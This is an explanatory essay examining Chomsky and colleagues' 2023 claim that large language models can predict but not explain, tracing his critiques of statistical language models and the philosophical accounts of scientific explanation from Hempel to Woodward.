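# Chomsky's claim that large language models cannot explain, and whether explanation is a fundamental limit of such systems

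## What did Chomsky say that language models cannot do?

Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull (2023) argued in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a guest essay published in the New York Times on March 8, 2023, that ChatGPT and programs like it can describe and predict but cannot explain, and that this failing comes from the way engineers build them. Chomsky (born 1928) is an American linguist whose book *Syntactic Structures* (1957) changed how scholars study language. He holds that children do not get their grammar from experience alone, and that everyone is born with a universal grammar that limits which languages a person can acquire. Roberts was a linguist at the University of Cambridge, and Watumull was director of artificial intelligence at Oceanit, a technology company (Oceanit, 2023).

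### What ChatGPT was in March 2023

ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In each small step of training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the piece that actually came next.

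Suppose the text runs "She let go of the apple and it" and the next word is "fell." A network that gave "fell" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.7, while one that gave it 0.01 gets a penalty of about 4.6. The procedure slightly changes all the adjustable numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to more text. After an enormous number of these changes, the network can write. It computes probabilities for the next piece of text, picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats. Nobody enters a rule of grammar or a law of physics at any point, and the penalty depends only on the text.

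Companies usually train the network further after this. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. It then used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards some outputs over others, to favor the answers people had ranked highly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On the day the essay appeared, Bove (2023), in *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are 'marvels of machine learning'*, described ChatGPT as the fastest-growing app in history but said it made glaring mistakes because it chose each next word without any way to check whether the last sentence was true. At the time, ChatGPT took in text and returned text, and it could not search the web or run a program to check a sum. Six days after the essay, on March 14, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4.

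### The argument in five premises

Chomsky and colleagues wrote for a newspaper and did not number their steps, but the case they make about explanation rests on five premises.

1. To explain something, one must say more than what is, was and will be the case. One must also say what is not the case, and what could and could not be.
2. Machine learning describes and predicts. It posits no causal mechanisms and no physical laws.
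3. Programs like ChatGPT can learn anything whatever, so they cannot tell the possible from the impossible.
4. Good explanatory theories are improbable, whereas these programs output what is probable.
5. These defects follow from the design of the programs and are therefore "ineradicable."

The first premise sets a standard, and the next three give separate reasons for thinking that chatbots don't meet it. These four criticize only some products on sale in early 2023, and the argument needs the fifth to cover future systems.

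The essay illustrates the standard with a dropped apple. "The apple falls" describes one event. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. It is useful and can be correct, but anyone who had watched enough apples fall could make it without knowing why they fall. "Any such object would fall" also covers objects that nobody has dropped and perhaps nobody ever will. The three authors call this a counterfactual conjecture. (A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different.) An explanation also includes a cause, which may be gravity acting as a force, the curvature of space-time "or whatever." The essay gives this example of a causal explanation: "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of ..."

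Someone who says that the apple would not have fallen without gravity goes further than someone who predicts that it will fall. The speaker picks out gravity, rather than the apple's color or the day of the week, as the circumstance the fall depended on. Watching apples in an orchard cannot settle whether this is true, because gravity acts on every one of them. The explanation therefore goes beyond the observations behind it, and for Chomsky and colleagues this step is what thinking consists of.

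The words "or whatever" allow either Newton's force or Einstein's curved space-time to serve as the explanation in the example, though they are different accounts of why things fall. Chomsky and his co-authors add that human explanations are often wrong and that the risk of error is part of thinking. Their standard therefore concerns the kind of statement someone makes, not whether it is true. This means that checking whether a chatbot's answers are correct cannot show whether it can explain. A wrong answer may still be an explanation, and in the authors' view a correct one may be only a successful prediction.

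Physics textbooks are full of sentences like "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity," and a program that has learned to continue text can produce one on request. ChatGPT therefore meets the requirement in Premise 1 if "say" is taken literally. To exclude ChatGPT, the premise has to concern how the program produces the sentence. The network may represent gravity as a cause and be able to use that representation to work out what would change if gravity were absent, or it may have registered only which words tend to appear with "apple" and "gravity." Chomsky and colleagues are sure of the second, and call ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching," but they do not offer a test that would distinguish the two in the case of the apple.

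Premise 2 is easy to accept as a statement about the training procedure. The penalty in the example above compares a probability with a word and involves no cause or law. But Chomsky and his co-authors also infer from it that the trained network contains no causal mechanisms. They anticipate the reply that good predictions are enough. Some enthusiasts, they write, take pride in programs that correctly predict the motion of bodies without using Newton's laws. They call this kind of prediction "pseudoscience" even when it succeeds, a strong word that shows how little weight they give to predictive accuracy by itself.

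The third premise is that ChatGPT's lack of limits on what it can learn is a defect, because explaining requires ruling possibilities out. A child hears a modest number of sentences, which a vast number of grammars would fit, yet quickly settles on the right one. The three authors attribute this to universal grammar, which has already excluded most of the alternatives. They see a similar narrowing in science, where people propose explanations and criticize them, and so limit what they can rationally consider. According to the essay, ChatGPT learns languages that humans could never acquire just as easily as it learns human ones, and it can learn that the earth is flat as readily as that it is round. A program without limits will, in the authors' terms, "overgenerate," producing truths and falsehoods alike.

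The example of impossible languages is stronger than the flat-earth example, because researchers can test whether a language model learns impossible languages as easily as possible ones. People, too, have believed that the earth is flat, and no inborn limit stopped them. Chomsky and his co-authors can fairly say that humans have ways of finding out that this belief is false. But that is a point about criticism and correction, and they would need a separate argument to show that a trained network can't have any such methods.

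Premise 4 draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists look for powerful and improbable theories. The essay again uses the example of a falling apple. Aristotle taught that apples fall because the earth is their natural place, which raises the question of why it is. Einstein's account, that mass bends space-time, seems much less likely at first, yet it tells people why apples fall. The essay contrasts this with programs that "trade merely in probabilities." But the probability that a theory is true differs from the probability that a certain word comes next in a text. A sentence stating Einstein's theory is a very likely continuation of a chapter on general relativity, however improbable the theory looked in 1915. The essay moves from one kind of probability to the other without argument, and of the three reasons for thinking that chatbots fail to meet the standard, this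 one depends most on a single word, "probability."

Besides the apple example, the essay gives one concrete case of an expected error, which is that a program may misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to." Much of the essay's second half makes a separate claim, that such programs cannot reason morally.

### How far the claim reaches

Chomsky and colleagues write that the day "may come" when artificial minds overtake human ones in insight and creativity, but they deny that it will come while "machine learning programs like ChatGPT continue to dominate the field." They also allow that the programs are useful for some things, such as helping with computer code or suggesting rhymes for light verse.

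The word "like" leaves unclear which systems the claim covers. Some sentences are about machine learning as a whole, which would include programs that play chess or predict the shapes of proteins. Others are about ChatGPT "and similar programs," which suggests chatbots trained on text. Chomsky and his co-authors also never say which design feature causes the defect. If it is training on next-word prediction, the claim may not apply to a model that gets much of its further training from rewards for correct proofs. If it is learning from data without built-in principles, the claim clearly applies to that model and to nearly everything the field has produced since. Readers have to decide which systems and which feature are meant before they can judge whether the defect is "ineradicable."

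### Two claims in one essay

The essay makes two different claims. The first is that a language model does not explain human language, so a scientist who studies ChatGPT will not learn from it why human languages have the grammar they have, or how children acquire it. This is the question of the model as theory. The second is that a language model cannot itself produce explanations, whether of language or of the falling apple in the essay's example. This is the question of the model as explainer.

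Either claim could be true without the other. A physicist can explain the tides without being a theory of the tides, and a program might likewise explain many things without linguists learning anything from it about how children learn to speak. Conversely, a small simulation of how infants pick up verb endings might be an excellent theory of that process but be unable to explain anything to anyone. Evidence on one claim is therefore not automatically evidence on the other, although people arguing publicly about the essay have often treated it that way.

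In the weeks after publication Chomsky gave two interviews about the essay, and both times he dealt almost entirely with the model as theory. Mirfakhraie (2023), in *ChatGPT and human intelligence*, emailed him the arguments of critics who thought that chatbots had refuted his account of language. Chomsky answered that language models are "incapable in principle of shedding light on language acquisition by humans," and gave two reasons. The lesser reason was that models scan astronomical amounts of text, while studies of what young children hear show that children have sparse evidence. More data-efficient models might in principle meet that objection. The greater reason was premise 3 of the essay applied to language, that the models do just as well with languages that humans cannot acquire the way children do. He compared the models to a physicist who lists things that happen and things that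 cannot happen without distinguishing the two. Asked whether models might one day replace linguistics as a way of understanding the human language faculty, he replied that their basic design made this impossible.

The second interview, *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For* (Polychroniou, 2023), came out on May 3. In it, Chomsky distinguished engineering, which aims at useful products, from science, which aims at understanding. Biologists have worked hard to discover how insects navigate over long distances. He imagined someone telling them that the problem is solved because airline pilots navigate just as well. People would laugh, he said, and they ought to laugh equally when someone offers a chatbot as an account of how children learn to talk. He argued that more data and computing power would improve the imitation but still not explain how children learn. He also said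 that anyone who proposes language models as a theory of human language must show that the models fail on impossible languages, as such a theory should.

In the same interview, Chomsky conceded that programs could surpass human capabilities, answering "definitely yes" if "capabilities" meant performance. He said that pocket calculators had done so long ago. He distinguishes competence, the knowledge a person possesses, from performance, the use of that knowledge, and traces the distinction to Aristotle. He also told Polychroniou that performance includes the inner use of language in thought, and he mentioned reflection and planning. By that definition, working out why an apple falls seems to count as performance. If so, Chomsky had allowed that some future machine might do it as well as a person, which fits the essay's "that day may come." He did not say that a language model could be that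 machine or repeat the argument that it could not, and the apple example appears in neither interview.

Chomsky told Polychroniou that a program is "basically a theory written in a notation that can be executed by a computer." This view helps to explain why the two claims are so close together. Someone who thinks of programs this way would naturally ask what ChatGPT is a theory of, and whether the theory is any good. When asked whether chatbots could match human linguistic competence, Chomsky answered that their design keeps them from meeting the minimal condition for a theory of human language. An engineer would treat what the program can do and what it teaches scientists about people as separate questions.

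Chomsky told Polychroniou that he and Roberts had been consultants who agreed with the essay's text, and that Watumull was its actual author. The wording is therefore less Chomsky's own than the essay's reception suggests. He endorsed the general claim that such programs cannot explain, but the claim he defended at length in his own words is the narrower one about human language.

A stroke in June 2023 ended Chomsky's public work. A year later, ABC News' *Linguist and activist Noam Chomsky hospitalized in his wife's native country* reported that he had difficulty speaking. In February 2026, his wife's *Official Statement from Valeria Chomsky Regarding Jeffrey Epstein* said that he was under round-the-clock care and "completely unable to speak or engage in public discourse." So he has not publicly judged any language model that appeared after the spring of 2023, including those trained to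 reason at length before they answer.

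## Why did Chomsky think statistical models leave language unexplained?

When the New York Times essay appeared in 2023, Chomsky had been criticizing statistical models of language for 66 years, and his reason had changed. In 1957 he argued that such models cannot tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, an objection that a better model can answer. By 2011 he was arguing that a model could match the data very closely and still explain nothing, which greater accuracy cannot answer. His main complaint in 2023 was that language models learn too much, including languages that no child could acquire.

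### The sentence and its reversal

*Syntactic Structures* treats a language as a set of sentences, and a grammar as a device that generates all the grammatical strings of words and none of the ungrammatical ones. Chomsky asked what makes a string grammatical, and used a pair of examples to rule out two tempting answers:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

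Both strings are nonsense, yet any English speaker knows that only "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, so meaning cannot explain the difference. People read the grammatical string aloud with normal sentence intonation, but they read the reversed one with a falling tone on every word and find it much harder to learn and remember.

Chomsky thought that probability also failed to distinguish the two strings. He assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English discourse, so any statistical model would have to reject both "on identical grounds." Similarly, "whale" and "of" may never have followed the words "I saw a fragile," but every speaker knows at once that only "whale" can. He concluded that models based on probability offer "no particular insight" into some basic questions of syntax. In a footnote, he allowed that statistical studies of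 how people use language could be rewarding once the grammar was known, and that a more elaborate link between statistics and syntax was not unthinkable, though every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

The book's other argument rests on nesting rather than on rare word combinations. Communication engineers of the time pictured a speaker as a machine with a fixed number of internal states, which produces one word each time it moves from state to state. In English, "if" calls for a later "then," "either" calls for a later "or," and a whole sentence with pairs of its own can stand in between. The machine has to keep track of every open pair. Nesting has no limit in principle, but the number of states is fixed, so at some depth two different sets of open pairs will put the machine in the same state. It will then accept a wrong ending for one of them. Chomsky had already reported in *Three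 Models for the Description of Language* (1956) that models of this kind do not come closer to an English grammar when they take more preceding words into account.

This argument is sound, but it applies only to one family of models and to nesting deeper than any speaker can follow. It doesn't show that every statistical model must misjudge the sentences people actually say and hear.

### Pereira's calculation

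*Formal grammar and information theory* (Pereira, 2000) identified a gap in Chomsky's "colorless green ideas" argument. A model gives zero probability to a string that has never occurred only if it copies its probabilities straight from past frequencies. Statisticians avoid this because such a model reproduces the accidents of its sample and predicts new cases badly. They use smoothing, which reserves some probability for events missing from the sample. One of the earliest smoothing methods, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, came out in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

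Pereira, then at AT&T's research laboratories, built a very simple model and tried it on the two strings. It predicts each word from the one before it, but by way of 16 hidden word classes:

P(next word | previous word) = Σ over classes c of P(c | previous word) × P(next word | c)

The previous word makes some classes more likely, and each class makes some next words more likely. The model can therefore give a reasonable probability to a pair of words that never occurs in its data, if similar words do occur together. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it has about 320,000 numbers to learn, compared with 100 million in a full table of word pairs. A standard procedure derived the classes from newspaper text without anyone specifying them.

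Pereira found that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. Other models give different ratios, but in the same direction. Peter Norvig later got a ratio of about 10,000 from a cruder model without word classes, using books from 1800 to 1954 so that the data could not include Chomsky's sentence. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, got about 38 from a model that uses three words at a time. They are sympathetic to Chomsky's kind of grammar but concede that his argument fails for this pair.

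Still, a ratio between two orderings of the same five words does not define "grammatical." Chomsky had also claimed that ranking all strings of a given length by probability would leave grammatical and ungrammatical ones mixed throughout the list. Pereira's result does not address that claim. Sprouse and colleagues tested something close to it on sentences from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, along with all 120 orderings of Chomsky's five words. They used two probability models, one of them a neural network of an older design than ChatGPT's. The models captured between 13% and 31% of the fine gradations in how acceptable people find sentences, which ordinary grammars do not try to predict. But compared with ordinary grammars, they lost 43% to 49% of the coverage in sorting good sentences from bad, and 12% to 35% in getting the contrast right in carefully matched examples. These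 losses were measured on models from 2018 and do not establish a limit on later ones.

### What "explain" meant in 1965

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky defined what counts as explanation in linguistics. A grammar is descriptively adequate if it correctly describes what a native speaker knows about the language. A general theory of language is explanatorily adequate if it also shows how a child arrives at that grammar, rather than another, from the available evidence.

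The idea grew out of the earlier book, *Syntactic Structures*. Lightfoot, a linguist who introduced its second edition in 2002, points out that the book does not discuss the mind. It describes a linguist who has a collection of sentences and needs a theory to pick the best grammar for them. If a child takes the linguist's place, the same theory becomes an account of how people acquire language.

In *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012), an interview for The Atlantic, Chomsky discussed a sentence that illustrates what the standard requires: "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim." Here "instinctively" goes with "swim," although "fly" is nearer and would make more sense. If a child has heard only simple sentences such as "Instinctively, eagles swim," a rule that attaches the adverb to the nearest verb fits the evidence as well as one that attaches it to the main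 verb. A grammar with the main-verb rule describes English correctly, but to explain English in the 1965 sense, a linguist must also say why children settle on that rule when counting words would be easier. Chomsky's answer is that the human system for syntax is not built to use word order in this way.

A language model could attach "instinctively" correctly in every sentence anyone tried without answering this question. It would help to answer it only if it learned the rule from the kind of evidence children have, in roughly the way they do. A general learning procedure that led from a child's evidence to an adult's grammar would meet this standard as well as an inborn grammar would.

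### Bees, office windows and Norvig's reply

In 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the turn toward models that learn probabilities from huge amounts of experience. According to MIT's transcript, *Brains, Minds and Machines*, Chomsky began with a case in which statistics had helped. Speech has no gaps between words, so infants must find the boundaries. The next sound is fairly predictable inside a word and much less so at the end of one. In 1955, Chomsky had assumed that looking for these drops in predictability would reveal the words. The linguist Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It works much better if the learner also assumes that each word has a single peak of stress. Chomsky said that all the successes he knew of similarly combined statistics with some basic property of language.

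He then turned to researchers who ignore the structure of language and count "approximating unanalyzed data" as success. He said someone could film bees swarming and run enough statistics on the film to predict their next move better than bee scientists can, but the scientists would not care, because that isn't what they are trying to do. Statistics on film of whatever happens outside his office window could likewise predict what will happen there next better than the physics department can. Chomsky called this notion of success new in the history of science. Some retellings have him talking about the dance of a returning bee. They follow a Technology Review report, reproduced in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, but the transcript has him talking about bees swarming.

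The linguist Mark Liberman, a former student of Chomsky's, noticed that the bee comparison combines a claim about the goal of science with a claim about its method. Chomsky holds that the goal is explanation, and that scientists should run contrived experiments and not simply observe things in their natural state. Liberman's Language Log post *Straw men and Bee Science* shows that the history of bee research contradicts the claim about method. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bees, began studying them because a distinguished colleague had concluded from laboratory tests that they were color-blind, which anyone who had watched them among flowers would find hard to believe. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee spent all 25 days of its life. But they collected these observations to find out how bees navigate and divide their work, so their research doesn't contradict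 Chomsky's claim about the goal.

Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He drew five objections from Chomsky's remarks at MIT and earlier writing, and answered each.

| Chomsky's objection, as Norvig states it | Norvig's answer |
|---|---|
| Engineering success is irrelevant to science. | It does not prove that a model is right, but it is evidence that the model gets something right. |
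| Modeling facts accurately is like collecting butterflies. Science looks for principles. | Science needs facts and theories, and most of its history has consisted of gathering facts. |
| Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight. | Nobody can understand billions of numbers one at a time, but researchers can study where a model fails and how it improves with more data. |
| People do not choose words by looking up probabilities. | That counts against simple chains of words, not against all probabilistic models. A listener has to infer the likeliest meaning from noisy sound. |
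| Statistical models provably cannot learn language, so it must be innate. | The proof concerns a task that children do not face. People have some inborn ability, but it may not be specific to language. |

The objection about insight matters most here, and Norvig's examples suggest that it applies to some statistical models but not others. The ideal gas law gives the pressure of a gas from the number of molecules, the temperature and the volume. It is statistical because it ignores what any single molecule does, yet it gives physicists both good predictions and understanding. Norvig's other example is spelling. In a trillion words of English, the rule "I before E" is right about 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers this to about 75%. A model that stored the probability of every four-letter sequence could be far more accurate, but Norvig grants that it would offer no concise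 insight into how spelling works.

Norvig was less convincing about the history of science. He looked through then-current issues of Science and Cell and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged that every item was more about modeling the world accurately than about insight. He acknowledged that the judgment was ill-defined and that he might be biased. Most readers would also find it hard to separate accurate modeling from insight in a typical scientific paper.

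Norvig accepted part of Chomsky's criticism, drawing on a distinction from the statistician Leo Breiman. Some statisticians assume that a fairly simple process produced their data and try to estimate it. Others fit whatever complicated function predicts best, and do not expect its form to resemble the process in nature. Norvig thought Chomsky was really objecting to this second practice, and agreed that it describes what happens without explaining why. But he denied that linguists should therefore prefer the simpler theory. A simple theory may be easy to understand but false if language is messy. Chomsky had proposed that languages differ in a small set of switches, one of which determines whether speakers may leave out a subject pronoun. Spanish speakers can say "Tengo hambre" (literally "have hunger"), while English speakers usually have to say "I'm hungry." But English speakers also drop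 pronouns in some settings, and Norvig thought a yes-or-no switch was too crude to account for this.

Chomsky restated his position to Katz the following year. Better statistics would give an ever closer approximation to the archives of The Wall Street Journal, he said, "but you learn nothing about the language." He had once called the notion of the probability of a sentence entirely useless, and he now said that anyone could compute such a number but it wouldn't mean anything. He also told Katz, however, that there was nothing wrong with probability theory, and that the question was what people used it for. His objection had changed considerably since 1957, when he argued that probability gave the wrong answer.

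Chomsky offered Katz one new argument. An ape and a human infant hear the same noise, and the ape can do roughly the same statistical analysis, but only the infant picks out the parts that belong to language. This is good evidence that humans have something apes lack. It doesn't show that the difference is a grammar, and Norvig had already agreed that people have some inborn capacity for language.

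### Piantadosi and his critics

Large language models, which are much better statistical models than earlier ones, revived the dispute. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2023 that "modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language." In his view, neural networks learn grammar even though their design places few limits on what they could learn, so children may not need an inborn grammar either. He expected that training on small amounts of text would inevitably improve. He also treated the models themselves as theories of language.

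Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, answered him on each count. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, and by the age of three or four they follow most of the grammar of their language. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which a child would need about 30,000 years to hear. Mathematical work on learning shows that no procedure can learn every possible language from a feasible amount of data in a feasible time, so a learner that manages with little data must start with a restricted set of candidates. If engineers build a network that learns from as little text as a child hears, Kodner and colleagues argue, it will be because the design already favors some languages over others. They ask how such a bias differs from universal grammar.

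Chomsky's universal grammar is specific to language, whereas a network's bias might be a general preference that also suits other patterns. Their argument also creates a problem for the New York Times essay. To show that networks are not blank slates, they cite a 2020 experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained several kinds of network on a few examples that fit both a rule based on nested structure and a rule based on linear order. Transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, apparently settled on the nested rule, while some older designs settled on the linear one. If transformers come with such preferences, the essay was wrong to say that ChatGPT learns anything with equal ease. Defenders of Chomsky's linguistics can't hold both that language models have no built-in limits and that they succeed because of such limits. Experiments with impossible languages test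 for these limits more directly.

Kodner and colleagues also deny that similar behavior shows a similar mechanism. Two clocks can look the same and keep the same time although one is digital and the other has gears. Treating a network as a model of the mind therefore requires independent evidence that it works as the mind does, and they think the evidence suggests that it does not. Children learning English, German or Spanish overapply regular patterns in 5% to 10% of cases, as in "feeled" for "felt." They very rarely make the opposite mistake of inventing an irregular form, such as "wang" for "winged." After forty years of work, neural networks still did not reproduce this imbalance, even when they were highly accurate overall.

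High accuracy can be misleading, as they show with BLiMP, a widely used set of test sentences. One part is meant to test whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject when other words come between them. In two-thirds of these sentences, the verb comes right after the subject. In the remaining third, another noun stands between them, but the subject is always the leftmost noun, so a model could get a perfect score by matching the verb to the leftmost noun. Language models may not use this shortcut, but a high score on this part of BLiMP can't show that they have learned the rule.

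### Models as evidence of what is possible

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, say both camps treat the question as all or nothing. They place Chomsky, Kodner and colleagues, and the linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir in a group that holds that language models are irrelevant to linguistics. Another group, which includes Piantadosi, Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything, holds that the models can replace traditional theories. Ambridge and Blything argued in 2024 that language models predict people's judgments about how verbs combine with other words better than existing theories do. Some in this group add that language may resemble a financial market, with no simple principles for a theory to find, in which case no short, understandable explanation exists.

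Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald took a middle position in 2025. As Suzuki and Sugawara summarize it, language models affect linguistic theory without replacing it. They are a proof of concept for a view some linguists had long held, that knowledge of language is a matter of degree and probability and grows out of use. Before there were working models, critics could doubt that a system built on this view would produce fluent language. That doubt is now hard to sustain, regardless of how human minds work.

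Suzuki and Sugawara develop this idea with a distinction from the philosophy of science. A how-possibly explanation shows how something could come about, while a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that really produces it. Their example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1971 placed two kinds of token on a grid and moved any token when fewer than about a third of its neighbors were of its own kind. Even with this low threshold, the grid separated into blocks. The result gave anyone who believed that segregation requires strong prejudice a reason to doubt it, although it did not show how any real city became segregated.

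Language models can do the same for claims about what is necessary, and linguists in Chomsky's tradition make many such claims. Suppose a linguist holds that no learner could acquire a certain rule without a particular inborn constraint. If a network without that constraint acquires the rule, that counts against the claim, even if the network is nothing like a brain.

How strongly a network's success in learning the rule counts against Chomsky depends on the exact wording of the claim. Linguists who appeal to inborn grammar usually say that children could not learn the rule from the limited speech they hear, so a network that has read hundreds of billions of words is not a counterexample. A counterexample would have to learn from similarly limited input. It would also have to lack the constraint, which is hard to establish because researchers understand networks' built-in biases so poorly.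 And it would have to learn the rule itself, not a shortcut such as picking the leftmost noun. An experiment that met all three conditions would count against Chomsky's account of how children learn but would not provide a replacement for it.

### Would an accurate but opaque model explain anything?

Kodner and colleagues argue that a language model is not a scientific theory, for two reasons. First, companies keep so much about their models secret that other scientists can't reproduce the results. Second, even when a model is open, researchers are far from understanding how it works, so they get only predictions from it, and "prediction is not explanation." They compare the models to the system of Ptolemy, a second-century astronomer, in which each planet traveled on a small circle, an epicycle, whose center traveled on a larger one. The system was wrong, but it predicted the planets' positions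 fairly accurately.

This example shows that a theory can predict well and be false. It has little bearing on opacity, because Ptolemy's system was transparent. Anyone who knew geometry could follow it and work out what would change if one of the circles were larger. It may even count as an explanation by the standard of the 2023 essay, which allows explanations to be mistaken. Language models have the opposite problem, because it is unclear what theory of language they represent, if any, and so it is hard to judge whether they are wrong.

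A puzzle from Norvig's reply shows the issue more clearly. When the US Supreme Court meets, each of the n justices present shakes hands with every other. To find the number of handshakes, a person can use the formula n × (n − 1) / 2 or a table that covers every case from zero justices to nine. Both give the same answers in that range, including 36 for nine justices, so Norvig calls them the same theory. But he also remarks that the formula is more useful for working out what happens if Congress adds a justice. For ten justices, the formula gives 45 and the table has no entry. Someone who knows why the formula works (everyone shakes hands with everyone else, and halving avoids counting each handshake twice) can also adapt it to a hockey game, where players shake hands only with the other team. The table and the formula are equally accurate about every case on record but differ over cases that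 have not occurred, which is where Chomsky and his co-authors located the difference between prediction and explanation. The example supports Chomsky's inference that accuracy alone does not amount to an explanation.

But a language model does more than look up stored text. Pereira's model, with its 16 word classes, could handle word pairs that didn't appear in the newspapers it was trained on, and large language models regularly handle new sentences. Something in the network must capture general patterns, and researchers can try to find out what it is. One method is to train a probe, a small program that reads a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from the numbers inside the network. Kodner and colleagues accept that probes give some understanding but warn that they too can pick up shortcuts. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To find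 out whether the network uses it, researchers can change those numbers and see whether the verb changes from "is" to "are." If it does, they know what the network would have written had its record of the subject been different, and they have explained part of its behavior by identifying a cause.

Opacity therefore depends on what researchers know at a given time. Kodner and colleagues limit their conclusion to the present, saying that neural networks "currently explain very little about language." Chomsky told an interviewer in the same year that language models were incapable in principle of shedding light on how humans acquire language. Opacity can't support that stronger claim, because it may lessen as research continues.

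Explaining how a network works doesn't explain how people use language, just as learning how a digital clock works doesn't explain the gears in a mechanical one. Suzuki and Sugawara set two conditions that a model must meet before it can explain how human language works. It must take in the same kind of input as people do and broadly predict their behavior, including their mistakes. Its internal steps must also correspond to steps in the brain at some suitable level of abstraction. They judge that current language models meet neither condition. Research on the inside of networks can supply only half of the comparison that the second condition requires. The other half has to come from studies of people, where linguists and neuroscientists can't change a single number and see which word comes out, as researchers can with a network.

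## What counts as an explanation?

Chomsky and colleagues define explanation with a single example, a falling apple. Philosophers of science have argued over the definition since the 1940s, and their answers lead to quite different tests for a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, most accounts allow that a statement can be accurate and well supported and still explain nothing, which is also the essay's starting point. For example, a field guide may describe a bird perfectly without explaining why it looks as it does. Philosophers ask what it takes to explain why something happens, and they set aside some everyday uses of the word, such as explaining how to bake a pie. A chatbot's clear recipes are therefore not evidence of whether it can explain in this sense.

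### Deduction from laws

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that people explain an event by deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. The deduction must fail without the law. For example, we can deduce where Mars will be on a later date from Newton's laws and the masses, present positions and velocities of Mars and the sun. Hempel held that such an argument gives understanding because it shows that the event "was to be expected." When a law gives only probabilities, he required it to make the event highly probable.

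This account puts explanation very close to prediction. An astronomer can use the same derivation to predict where Mars will be and, later, to explain why it is there. Popper, whom the essay quotes, held a similar view. Popper (1962) wrote in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* that a theory, combined with other accepted theories and the starting conditions, must let scientists deduce the observations that created the problem. Unlike the essay, he did not require a cause there.

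To test a machine by Hempel's standard, an examiner could supply laws and starting conditions and ask for a derivation. But a valid derivation can fail to explain, as philosophers showed with a flagpole. If the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s:

s = h / tan θ

A ten-meter pole casts a ten-meter shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, using the same law about light and equally valid logic, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is ten meters tall.

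Wesley Salmon gave a second counterexample. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not get pregnant. The argument meets Hempel's conditions, but the pills have nothing to do with the result. Salmon first tried to exclude such cases by counting a factor as explanatory only if it changes the probability of the outcome. This excludes the pills, because they don't change a man's probability of getting pregnant.

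Statistics alone cannot settle what causes what. Low air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings storms. Suppose instead that the barometer's reading lowered the pressure, which then brought the storm. In both cases, the records would show that low readings go with storms, and that the link disappears among days with equal pressure. Salmon later abandoned the purely statistical account. His difficulty lends some support to the essay's distrust of "brute correlations," since even a complete list of them can leave the causes undetermined.

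### What would change if something else changed?

James Woodward's account uses interventions to deal with both counterexamples. An intervention changes one thing from outside, as in an experiment, and can affect the outcome only through that thing. Adding two meters to the flagpole makes the shadow longer, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on the ground doesn't change the pole's height. If John Jones stops taking the pills, he still will not get pregnant.

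The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates the account with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The strength of the field is

E = λ / (2π ε₀ r)

where λ is the charge on each meter of wire, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. Physicists derive the formula from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two charges, and they can use the same law to work out the field if someone bends the wire into a loop. The wire's color plays no part in the derivation, and painting the wire would not change the field. For Woodward, an explanation consists of this ability to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions."

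Woodward (1997) required the relationship between cause and effect in an explanation to be invariant, but not necessarily a law of nature. An invariant relationship stays the same while other things change. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, holds only until the stretching damages the spring, but it still explains the pull within that range. Newton's law of gravity holds over a far wider range, so it can be used to answer more questions.

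Of all these accounts, Woodward's is the closest to the essay's definition. "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity" answers a what-if question. But it answers only one, and in Woodward's account explanation comes in degrees. Someone who knows Newton's law can also say that the apple would accelerate half as fast if the earth had half its mass and the same size. A machine should therefore face a long series of such questions, including some about changes that make no difference. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl similarly ranks causal questions in three levels, about what people observe, what would happen if they intervened, and what would have happened otherwise.)

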